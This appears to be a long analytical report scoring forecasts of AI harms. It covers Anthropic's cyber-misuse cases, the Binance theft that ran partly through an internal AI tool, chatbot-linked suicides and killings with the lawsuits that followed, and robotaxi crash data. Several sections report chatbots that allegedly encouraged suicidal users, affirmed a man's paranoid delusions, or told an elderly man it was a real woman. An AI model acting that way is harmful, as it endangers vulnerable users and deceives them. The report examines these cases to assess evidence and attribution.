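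In the report, Anthropic also tries to measure "uplift", which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. A strict contribution rule requires this comparison. Anthropic judged uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, which are hard to convert into dollars.

These cases cannot show how common AI-assisted attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and described them as atypical. It can see only the use of its own models, and the cases leave out attackers it did not notice. The cyberattackers used its less capable models, not the Fable or Mythos classes, so the cases are weak evidence of what the strongest AI would add to an attack.

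Verification is still a problem. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". An anonymous post is weak evidence of what security specialists think, but the complaint is fair when Anthropic is the only source.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This is the largest loss in the record that involves both an attacker and an AI system, in this case one belonging to Binance.

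The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were (Muncaster, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, 2026).

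In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that someone posing as a project director arranged several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that the computer's security programs did not detect.

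The attackers first used AI on October 20, when they used one of Binance's internal AI tools from the second engineer's computer to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the engineer they had first attacked in June, and it stored credentials for installing software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used those credentials to run a program that emptied wallets connected to the internet. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and took other currencies as well.

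Within days, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denied the accusation. Constantin reported that companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by November 3. That leaves a loss of roughly $3.45 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

### Whether the theft was an AI harm

Even the reduced loss is more than three times a $1 billion threshold, so the attribution rule determines whether the theft fulfils a forecast.

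The theft does not count under the malfunction rule, because people planned it and directed the tool, and nobody has reported that the tool did anything its new users did not want. Under the primary-cause rule, the thieves were mainly at fault, and any remaining blame would go first to Binance for its security arrangements.

It is unclear how the contribution rule applies to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other steps used a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and overly broad permissions, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

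Press accounts of Binance's investigation don't establish what the tool did on October 20, so it is unclear how much the AI mattered. The tool may already have had permission to reach other employees' computers, in which case any program with the same permission would have worked equally well for the attackers. Or the attackers may have had the tool work out a way into those computers, which would make its abilities important. After the theft, Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem.

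It is also unclear whether the theft would have failed without the tool. The attackers had already got into the wallet engineer's computer once, in June, through a search advertisement, so they might have found another way in. The theft therefore meets a loose contribution rule, which requires only that AI was part of the route. There is not yet enough evidence that it meets a strict one, which requires that the attack would probably have failed, or stolen far less, without AI.

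Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, attributed more to AI, saying that it was "just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). He may be right about hacking in general, but he did not say in that remark what AI had done for these attackers. He also has an obvious reason to blame new technology rather than lax permissions.

The attackers may have used AI of their own that nobody has found. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said they had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). After the theft, the money passed through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought people supervising ordinary automation were a more likely explanation for the speed than an AI agent.

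The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, so the group could pass a $1 billion threshold before anyone reported that it had used a victim's AI. The Binance theft set a record and was 4.5 times larger than the Bybit theft, but its size is weak evidence that AI helped, because Binance was also an unusually large target. According to Muncaster, Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026.

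### What cybercrime losses can show about AI

Single thefts are hard to interpret, so total losses might be a better guide. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, growing about 27% a year. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel of experts how these losses would change if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The table compares the median forecasts with a continuation of the 27% growth rate.

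| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth continues at 27% a year | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031, even the forecast that assumes rapid AI progress is below the trend. The experts expected AI to make cybercrime worse, but their median forecasts do not imply that growth in losses will speed up over the period as a whole. They did allow for this, giving a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress was rapid. Many of them expected AI to increase fraud through faked audio and video, automated selection of victims and personalised messages, as Brundage and colleagues had in 2018.

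The LEAP results include no estimate of AI's share of the losses. If losses would have stayed at their 2022 level without AI, then AI accounts for all of the increase since, or about half of the 2025 total. That is a rough upper limit, because losses would probably have grown anyway as more money moved online. If they would have grown by 10% a year without AI, its share is about 35%, and at 20% a year it is about 15%. Nobody knows what the growth rate would have been, so the totals are consistent with any share from almost nothing to about half.

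The difference between LEAP's two scenarios, $24 billion in 2031, is how much the experts thought faster AI progress would add. It is not AI's share either, because criminals would have AI in both scenarios.

A single theft could also determine which of the 2026 forecasts looks correct. The slow and rapid forecasts differ by $6 billion, slightly less than the thieves took from Binance. If the FBI includes that theft in its total for the year, the total could move from the slow forecast to the rapid one without any change in the speed of AI progress or the everyday level of fraud.

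### How the forecasts scored

The table gives the Brier score for the last forecast on each question. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, major attack using an LLM before September 30, 2024 | 35% | No | 0.12 |
| Metaculus, the same before 2025 | 0.4% | No | 0.00002 |
| Metaculus, $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 0.5% | No | 0.00003 |
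| Metaculus, Marcus group's question for 2025 | 19% | Unconfirmed | 0.04 if No, 0.66 if Yes |
| RAND, state attack on infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | No | 0.002 |

The low scores are weak evidence of skill, since someone who answered 0% every time would have done even better on the four questions known to have resolved No. The 0.4% forecast especially overstates the skill of the crowd that made it. That crowd's poor time-averaged score shows that it spent much of the period expecting a qualifying attack too soon.

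RAND's forecasters still put the probability at 4% when the question was about to close. They were probably unsure whether some attack that had already happened would qualify, since they can hardly have expected a new one in the last few hours.

It is unclear how Metaculus resolved the Marcus group's question, and people could disagree about whether the espionage campaign qualifies. The campaign took place in 2025, and AI played an important role in it, according to Anthropic. Thirty targets could count as large-scale, but a handful of successful intrusions might not. With only three forecasters, neither score would be much evidence of anyone's skill.

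The Binance theft happened four months too late to count for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question, which might otherwise have resolved Yes. RAND listed AI-assisted movement between computers in a network as a substantial use of AI, which fairly describes what the attackers did on October 20. The FBI linked the theft to a state, and the loss was thousands of times the $1 million minimum. The remaining doubt would have been whether Binance counts as financial infrastructure in a G20 country. A Yes would have raised the score for a 4% forecast from 0.002 to 0.92.

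The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. As of July 2026, the report acknowledged that this had not happened. The UN Security Council had debated AI in September 2025, but at a scheduled meeting.

Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their forecasts cannot be given a Brier score. They were largely right about the direction of change. Attackers have used AI to do work that once needed skilled people, and the Binance thieves used a victim's own AI system against the victim. Their timing was less accurate if their five-year horizon was a deadline, since the espionage campaign came more than two years after that period ended. Nothing as widespread as WannaLaugh has appeared. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace,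 which is difficult to judge. Anthropic and the FBI each named a suspected culprit, but the record would not include an attack that nobody could trace or that nobody connected to AI.

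## Deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gary Marcus predicted that the first death publicly tied to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide, would come in 2023. WIRED published the prediction that December. Marcus later called it one of his "darkest yet on-target predictions" in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*. He gave no probability and did not say how to decide whether a death was tied to a chatbot.

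The worry is older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was horrified that users believed it understood them. In a 1970s book, he argued that computers should not do some jobs, even if they did them better than people, because nobody would be accountable.

### The Belgian case of 2023

In late March 2023, the Belgian press reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot was based on GPT-J, a freely available language model, and was not Weizenbaum's earlier program of the same name. The man had become extremely anxious about climate change and raised the idea of sacrificing himself if the chatbot would save humanity.

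The man's widow blamed the chatbot, saying "Without Eliza, he would still be here". His therapist also thought the chatbot partly responsible, according to Marcus, who published a translation of the last conversation. In it, the chatbot questioned the man about his suicidal thoughts and did not urge him to get help. Marcus thought no competent professional would have handled the conversation that way. But he also wrote that the man was already vulnerable, that such deaths usually have several causes, and that nobody could be sure what part the chatbot had played.

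The prediction, as worded, came true nine months before its deadline. The man's widow, a therapist and a Belgian government minister had all publicly connected his death with a chatbot. The case meets a loose contribution rule but not a strict one, which would require better evidence than the widow's belief that he would have lived without the chatbot. The primary-cause rule is even harder to meet, since even Marcus said the chatbot was "certainly not" wholly responsible. The malfunction rule is uncertain because the chatbot's replies were presumably not what its makers wanted, but they may not have caused the death.

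If we read the prediction as a probability of 100%, its Brier score is a perfect 0, and a sceptic who had said 10% would have scored 0.81. But the question was easier than it looks, because some chatbot users were almost certain to die by suicide in 2023. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, which means about 900 suicides a year among ten million typical users. It was uncertain whether a family would find the conversations, blame the chatbot and tell the press.

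After the Belgian case, Marcus expected more such deaths, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", but set no deadline. One reader asked how Eliza's role differed from that of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for a wave of suicides after 1774. Marcus had already pointed to the number of users and to the intimacy people develop with chatbots. Unlike a novel, a chatbot also replies to what each user writes, so its makers have a chance to detect a crisis and respond to it.

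### Suicides that led to lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, accusing it of selling a dangerous and untested product without proper safeguards. In May 2025, a federal judge let the suit go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

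Garcia settled the case against Character.AI, its two founders and Google in January 2026, before a verdict. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The families that settled included that of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who died in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlements are weak evidence about what caused the deaths, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

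Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, citing his ChatGPT conversations as evidence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

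OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It added that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had broken the terms of use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

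Both sides rely on the same conversations, so they disagree more about the effect of ChatGPT's messages than about their content. If the parents are right, the death clearly meets the contribution rule. Whether it meets the malfunction rule is less clear. ChatGPT's failure to keep to its safeguards looks like a malfunction, but OpenAI describes what happened as misuse, which the rule excludes. Metaculus also excludes failures to monitor the AI, so stronger proof that OpenAI ignored its own warnings would make the death less likely to count under Metaculus's rules.

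The Raine case is one of a group that a San Francisco judge ordered in January 2026 to go forward together. The group has 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Of the eight cases that lawyers described in their request to the court, five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when a judge approved the team of lawyers who would lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

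More families have sued since. In January 2026, the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old American, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Marcus called the case particularly alarming because the logs show that Gordon tried to resist ChatGPT's alleged encouragement. In June, another mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Google faces a similar suit from the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025 after Gemini allegedly convinced him that he was on a secret mission to free his AI wife.

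### Killings, accidents and medical advice

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and he had discussed these delusions with ChatGPT, which affirmed them. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The suit by Adams's estate is one of the coordinated California cases, and OpenAI failed to stop the suit by Soelberg's estate in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

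As far as press accounts show, Soelberg did not ask ChatGPT to help him kill anyone, so his case is closer to a malfunction than cases in which a killer looks up practical information. A sane killer would clearly be more to blame than a chatbot, but a man with severe delusions is less responsible for what he does, and it is unclear how much of the blame then belongs to ChatGPT and how much to his illness.

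The deadliest recorded event linked to a chatbot is a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. The 18-year-old shooter killed six children and two adults, then died by suicide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Parents sue OpenAI over Canadian school shooting by transgender suspect* (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier for discussing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged it to alert the authorities. The company decided the activity did not meet its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

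Seven families sued OpenAI in April, accusing it of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective product (OPB, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

Much of the case against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concerns its staff's decision not to pass on a warning after the company's monitoring detected the danger. Because people made that decision, not ChatGPT, this part of the case doesn't meet the malfunction or primary-cause rules. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. If they prove that ChatGPT gave the shooter substantial help, the eight deaths would meet the contribution rule.

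Two people died in another shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025. The gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the attack, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A few people died without anyone intending it. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had begun to have episodes of confusion, fell in March 2025 on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. He died of his injuries. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had written a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Her case fits the three rules most easily. If the allegation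 is true, ChatGPT gave dangerously wrong advice, no doctor checked it, and she did not want to die, so her death would probably count under all three.

### The lawsuits by US states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike to keep people using it.

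The states' claims are mostly about consumer protection, so they depend on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. A state could probably win by proving that the company misled parents, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win would therefore do little to show whether those deaths meet a forecast's attribution rule. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

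OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", but admitted that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. In 2023, by comparison, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta over social media.

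### Why a count of cases does not measure the effect

By November 2026, press reports and court filings had linked at least 42 deaths to chatbots. The table counts every death with a reported link, whether or not the link has been proven, and includes attackers who died.

| Year of death | Suicides | Killings and attacks | Accidents, overdoses and illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
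| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 2026 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 19 |

The fall in suicides in 2026 probably reflects late reporting, because families often take months to find the conversations and sue. Setzer's mother sued eight months after his death, and the Colorado family took nearly two years. The total is also incomplete, because dozens of people have sued OpenAI and not every case attracts attention. But some of the 42 may not belong in the total, because in at least eight the main reported link is that someone asked a chatbot for information that was probably available elsewhere.

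A better list would still not show how many deaths chatbots caused. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at the global rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide each year even if chatbots have no effect. The 11 suicides in the table for 2025 are about one in 8,000 of that number. The real figure for users could be higher or lower, since suicide rates vary widely by age and country.

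A conversation with a chatbot shortly before a death does not prove that the chatbot caused it. If a fifth of the billion chatbot users talk to one on any given day, and suicidal users do so as often as everyone else, about 18,000 people a year would use a chatbot on the day they died by suicide, purely by coincidence. What the chatbot wrote is better evidence than the timing. A log in which it encourages a suicidal person is much stronger evidence against it than one in which it helps with homework, but even then no one can tell from the log what the person would have done without the chatbot.

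Chatbots could also cause or prevent many deaths without the effect appearing in any count. If they raised or lowered their users' suicide risk by 1%, about 900 more or fewer people would die each year. Cases of harm are much more likely to become public than cases of help, because families sue over deaths and a prevented death leads to no lawsuit.

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would be misleading, because people in distress may turn to chatbots more often. A randomised experiment would avoid that problem, but it would have to be enormous. If a company randomly split a billion users between two versions of its chatbot for a year and could learn of every death, each group would have about 45,000 suicides, and the totals would typically differ by about 300 through chance alone. A version that changed the risk by 1% would add or remove 450 deaths, which is too close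 to 300 for researchers to be confident that the effect was real.

### Evidence of harm and of help

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the most useful figures on users in crisis. The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. The 0.07% that Gomez and colleagues cited is a separate estimate of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some people are in both groups.

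These figures count people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse. At the global suicide rate, there would be about 1,400 suicides a week among 800 million people. Even if all of those who died had shown signs of suicidal intent to ChatGPT that week, they would be fewer than one in 800 of the 1.2 million.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly. Even a small rate of false alarms can distort the result. If the software correctly flagged 0.1% of users for signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flagged another 0.05%, a third of the flagged users would have shown no such signs.

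OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Clinicians reviewed 630 responses from difficult conversations and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. In a separate automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

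OpenAI wrote the standards and published its own results. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement is probably real, because Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that the share of harmful responses fell, though they relied partly on OpenAI's data. Such a large improvement also suggests that the earlier models, which hundreds of millions of people used, gave many bad answers.

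Stanford researchers found in 2025 that chatbots were not equipped to respond properly to people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and that some replies could make a crisis worse. In Maine, a state forensic psychologist testified that a man who killed his wife in 2025 had used ChatGPT up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine. Neither the study nor the testimony shows how common such harm is.

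There is less evidence that chatbots help. OpenAI believes ChatGPT can offer people a supportive space and guide them towards friends, family or professionals, and in Adam Raine's logs it often suggested turning to them. It is unknown how many people follow this advice, or how many would have found help anyway. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Marcus that AI could transform mental health care, "but not via a chatbot". He saw more promise in using it for paperwork and decision support.

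Chatbots could therefore be increasing or reducing suicides overall. They have very probably contributed to some deaths, since some reported replies directly encouraged suicidal people. They may also have prevented some, and either number could be far larger than the 17 suicides on record.

### Whether the total could reach 100 deaths

No single chatbot-linked event has come close to a threshold of 100 deaths. Eight people were murdered in Tumbler Ridge, and their deaths count only under the contribution rule, if at all.

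If chatbot-linked deaths continue at about 20 a year, the running total will pass 100 around the end of 2029. Without killings and attacks, the total so far is 20 and the rate is about 13 a year, which moves the date to around 2033. Both dates assume that every reported link is genuine, and both would come sooner if chatbot use or lawsuits grew faster. The creator of the Manifold question about 1,000 deaths would accept a running total for automated cars, but chatbot-linked deaths look much less likely to reach 1,000 than 100. At 20 a year, the total would be only about 220 when the question closes at the end of 2035, and few official reports would name a chatbot as a primary cause of most of those deaths.

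The billion-dollar question on Manifold excludes totals added up across separate incidents, so its example of a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves makes most sense if the deaths stem from one fault. For instance, a company might release an update that made its chatbot encourage suicidal users, and 100 of them might die before anyone withdrew it. The lawsuits over GPT-4o slightly resemble this example because several families blame the same design, but only five of the coordinated cases that lawyers described to the court concerned deaths.

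The question also requires someone to show that the deaths would not have happened without the AI. That may be possible for a hundred deaths as a group even when it is impossible for any one of them. If chatbots raise suicide risk among a billion users by just over 0.1%, they already cause 100 deaths a year. With good enough data, researchers might one day detect such an excess after a faulty update, without being able to identify anyone who would otherwise have lived. The question's written criteria do not cover that case.

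## Deaths and crashes involving automated driving

It is usually easier to find out what an AI did in a car crash than in a conversation before a suicide. The cars carry cameras and other sensors, police investigate road deaths, and US regulators make companies report many crashes. People still misread the crash figures, often because they mix up cars that need a human supervisor with cars that don't.

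### Driver assistance and driverless cars

A car with driver assistance (Level 2 automation), such as a Tesla on Autopilot, can steer and control its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Waymo robotaxi has Level 4 automation, so under certain conditions it does all the driving with nobody supervising. Level 3 cars, which may need a person in the driver's seat to take over, are very rare, and nobody has built a Level 5 car that could drive itself anywhere, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers.

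The level of automation affects who is to blame. If driver assistance fails to brake for a parked truck, the driver should have braked. Most crashes of this kind would therefore not count toward Metaculus's malfunction question, which excludes cases where a human failed to monitor the AI.

### Why the raw crash counts mislead

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes if the vehicle's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driver assistance, the rule covered crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. A report does not show that the automation caused the crash, since the driver may have switched the system off 20 seconds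 beforehand.

Companies at first had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, even scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) estimates how much this inflated the count, starting with 1,692 reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and removing them left 977 incidents. Excluding incidents off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash left 736. The researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 159 of those to the police. Fewer than one in ten of the original reports therefore described a crash that would normally appear in statistics on human drivers.

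In 2025, NHTSA set a minimum amount of damage for reporting minor crashes and dropped most duplicate reports. But companies still don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Promises, warnings and a bet

Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, suggested around 2010 that computers could reduce or even eliminate road deaths (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). More than 40,000 people die on US roads each year. The research organisation RAND cautioned in 2016 that proving self-driving cars safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

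Others expected early deaths to turn the public against the technology. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) observed that people treat deaths caused by computers differently from those caused by human drivers, though he thought this would probably change with experience. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, worried about software that a whole fleet shares, and told Zipper that bad software could turn the cars into "a death machine" without warning.

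Unlike these forecasts, those of traders on Manifold had both a probability and a deadline. On April 18, 2025, the traders gave a 60% chance of a deadly accident that year involving an autonomous vehicle with no driver present, and by May 24 they had lowered it to 54%. Their estimate for a deadly accident with a driver present fell from 83% to 77% between the same dates. An accident counted only if it resulted from a problem with the AI. The question's creator explained that the car must have crashed itself, "not because someone drove into it".

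### Deaths with driver assistance engaged

In 2019, a Tesla reportedly on Autopilot hit a parked SUV in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed one person standing nearby and seriously injured another, according to the AI Incident Database's *Automated driving systems*. In 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $100 million, most of it in punitive damages. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*, the jury found that Tesla's marketing had given a negligent driver a false sense of security. It assigned about a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

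NHTSA reached a similar view of Autopilot in general. When it closed its main investigation in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It has since opened inquiries into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs supervision, and into how that system performs in sun glare and fog. Flyingpenguin's *Waymo is Murder* gives a far higher figure of at least 59 deaths by 2025, but it is a polemical blog post by a critic of the industry, so its total is only a rough indication. Even 59 deaths would be well short of 100, and they happened in many separate crashes.

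### The Cruise case

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the curb. Zipper notes that a human driver would probably have stopped. The pedestrian survived and received about $10 million in a settlement. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

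A crash that injured one person led to the downfall of Cruise, a major robotaxi company, which supports the forecast of a backlash. But Cruise's lack of candour probably hurt the company as much as the crash did. Teoh and colleagues give one other example, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, which helped end Uber's programme. That car had a safety driver, according to NBC Bay Area. The backlash did not stop the rest of the industry, and in July 2026 Waymo was offering rides to the public in more than ten US cities.

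### Fatal crashes with a driverless car present

Driverless Waymo cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes. In January 2025, a reckless driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, including a Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to let a pedestrian cross. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* argues that the Waymos could not have prevented either death, even in theory.

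The Waymo's role in the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, is less clear. A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo did not start the crash, but the second impact may have added to his injuries.

The table applies the three attribution rules to these cases.

| Event | Malfunction rule | Primary-cause rule | Contribution rule |
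|---|---|---|---|
| Key Largo, 2019: one death | Disputed, because the driver was inattentive | Does not count | Counts |
| San Francisco, 2023: injuries from the Cruise dragging | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| San Francisco, January 2025: one death | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Tempe, September 2025: one death | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Dallas, August 2026: one death | Probably does not count | Does not count | Unclear |

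Less serious crashes follow a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's own descriptions of 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo cars have also hit people, including a 9-year-old in a school zone who suffered minor injuries. Federal investigators opened a case on that crash.

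### Waymo's safety comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance and compares that estimate with the number its cars had.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
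| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The estimate for human drivers comes from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that go unreported. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault, so the three in the top row probably include the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe.

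Using a different method, IIHS also found that Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The institute is independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's mileage and on companies' own descriptions of crashes.

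Henry Liu, who heads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo controls what it publishes and that its cars mostly drive on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's comparison partly accounts for the slower streets by leaving freeways out of the figure for human drivers too. Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their mileage, so they have fewer occupants to injure. That probably explains some but not all of the gap in injuries, because airbags open in empty cars too, and crashes in which an airbag opens are also down 82%.

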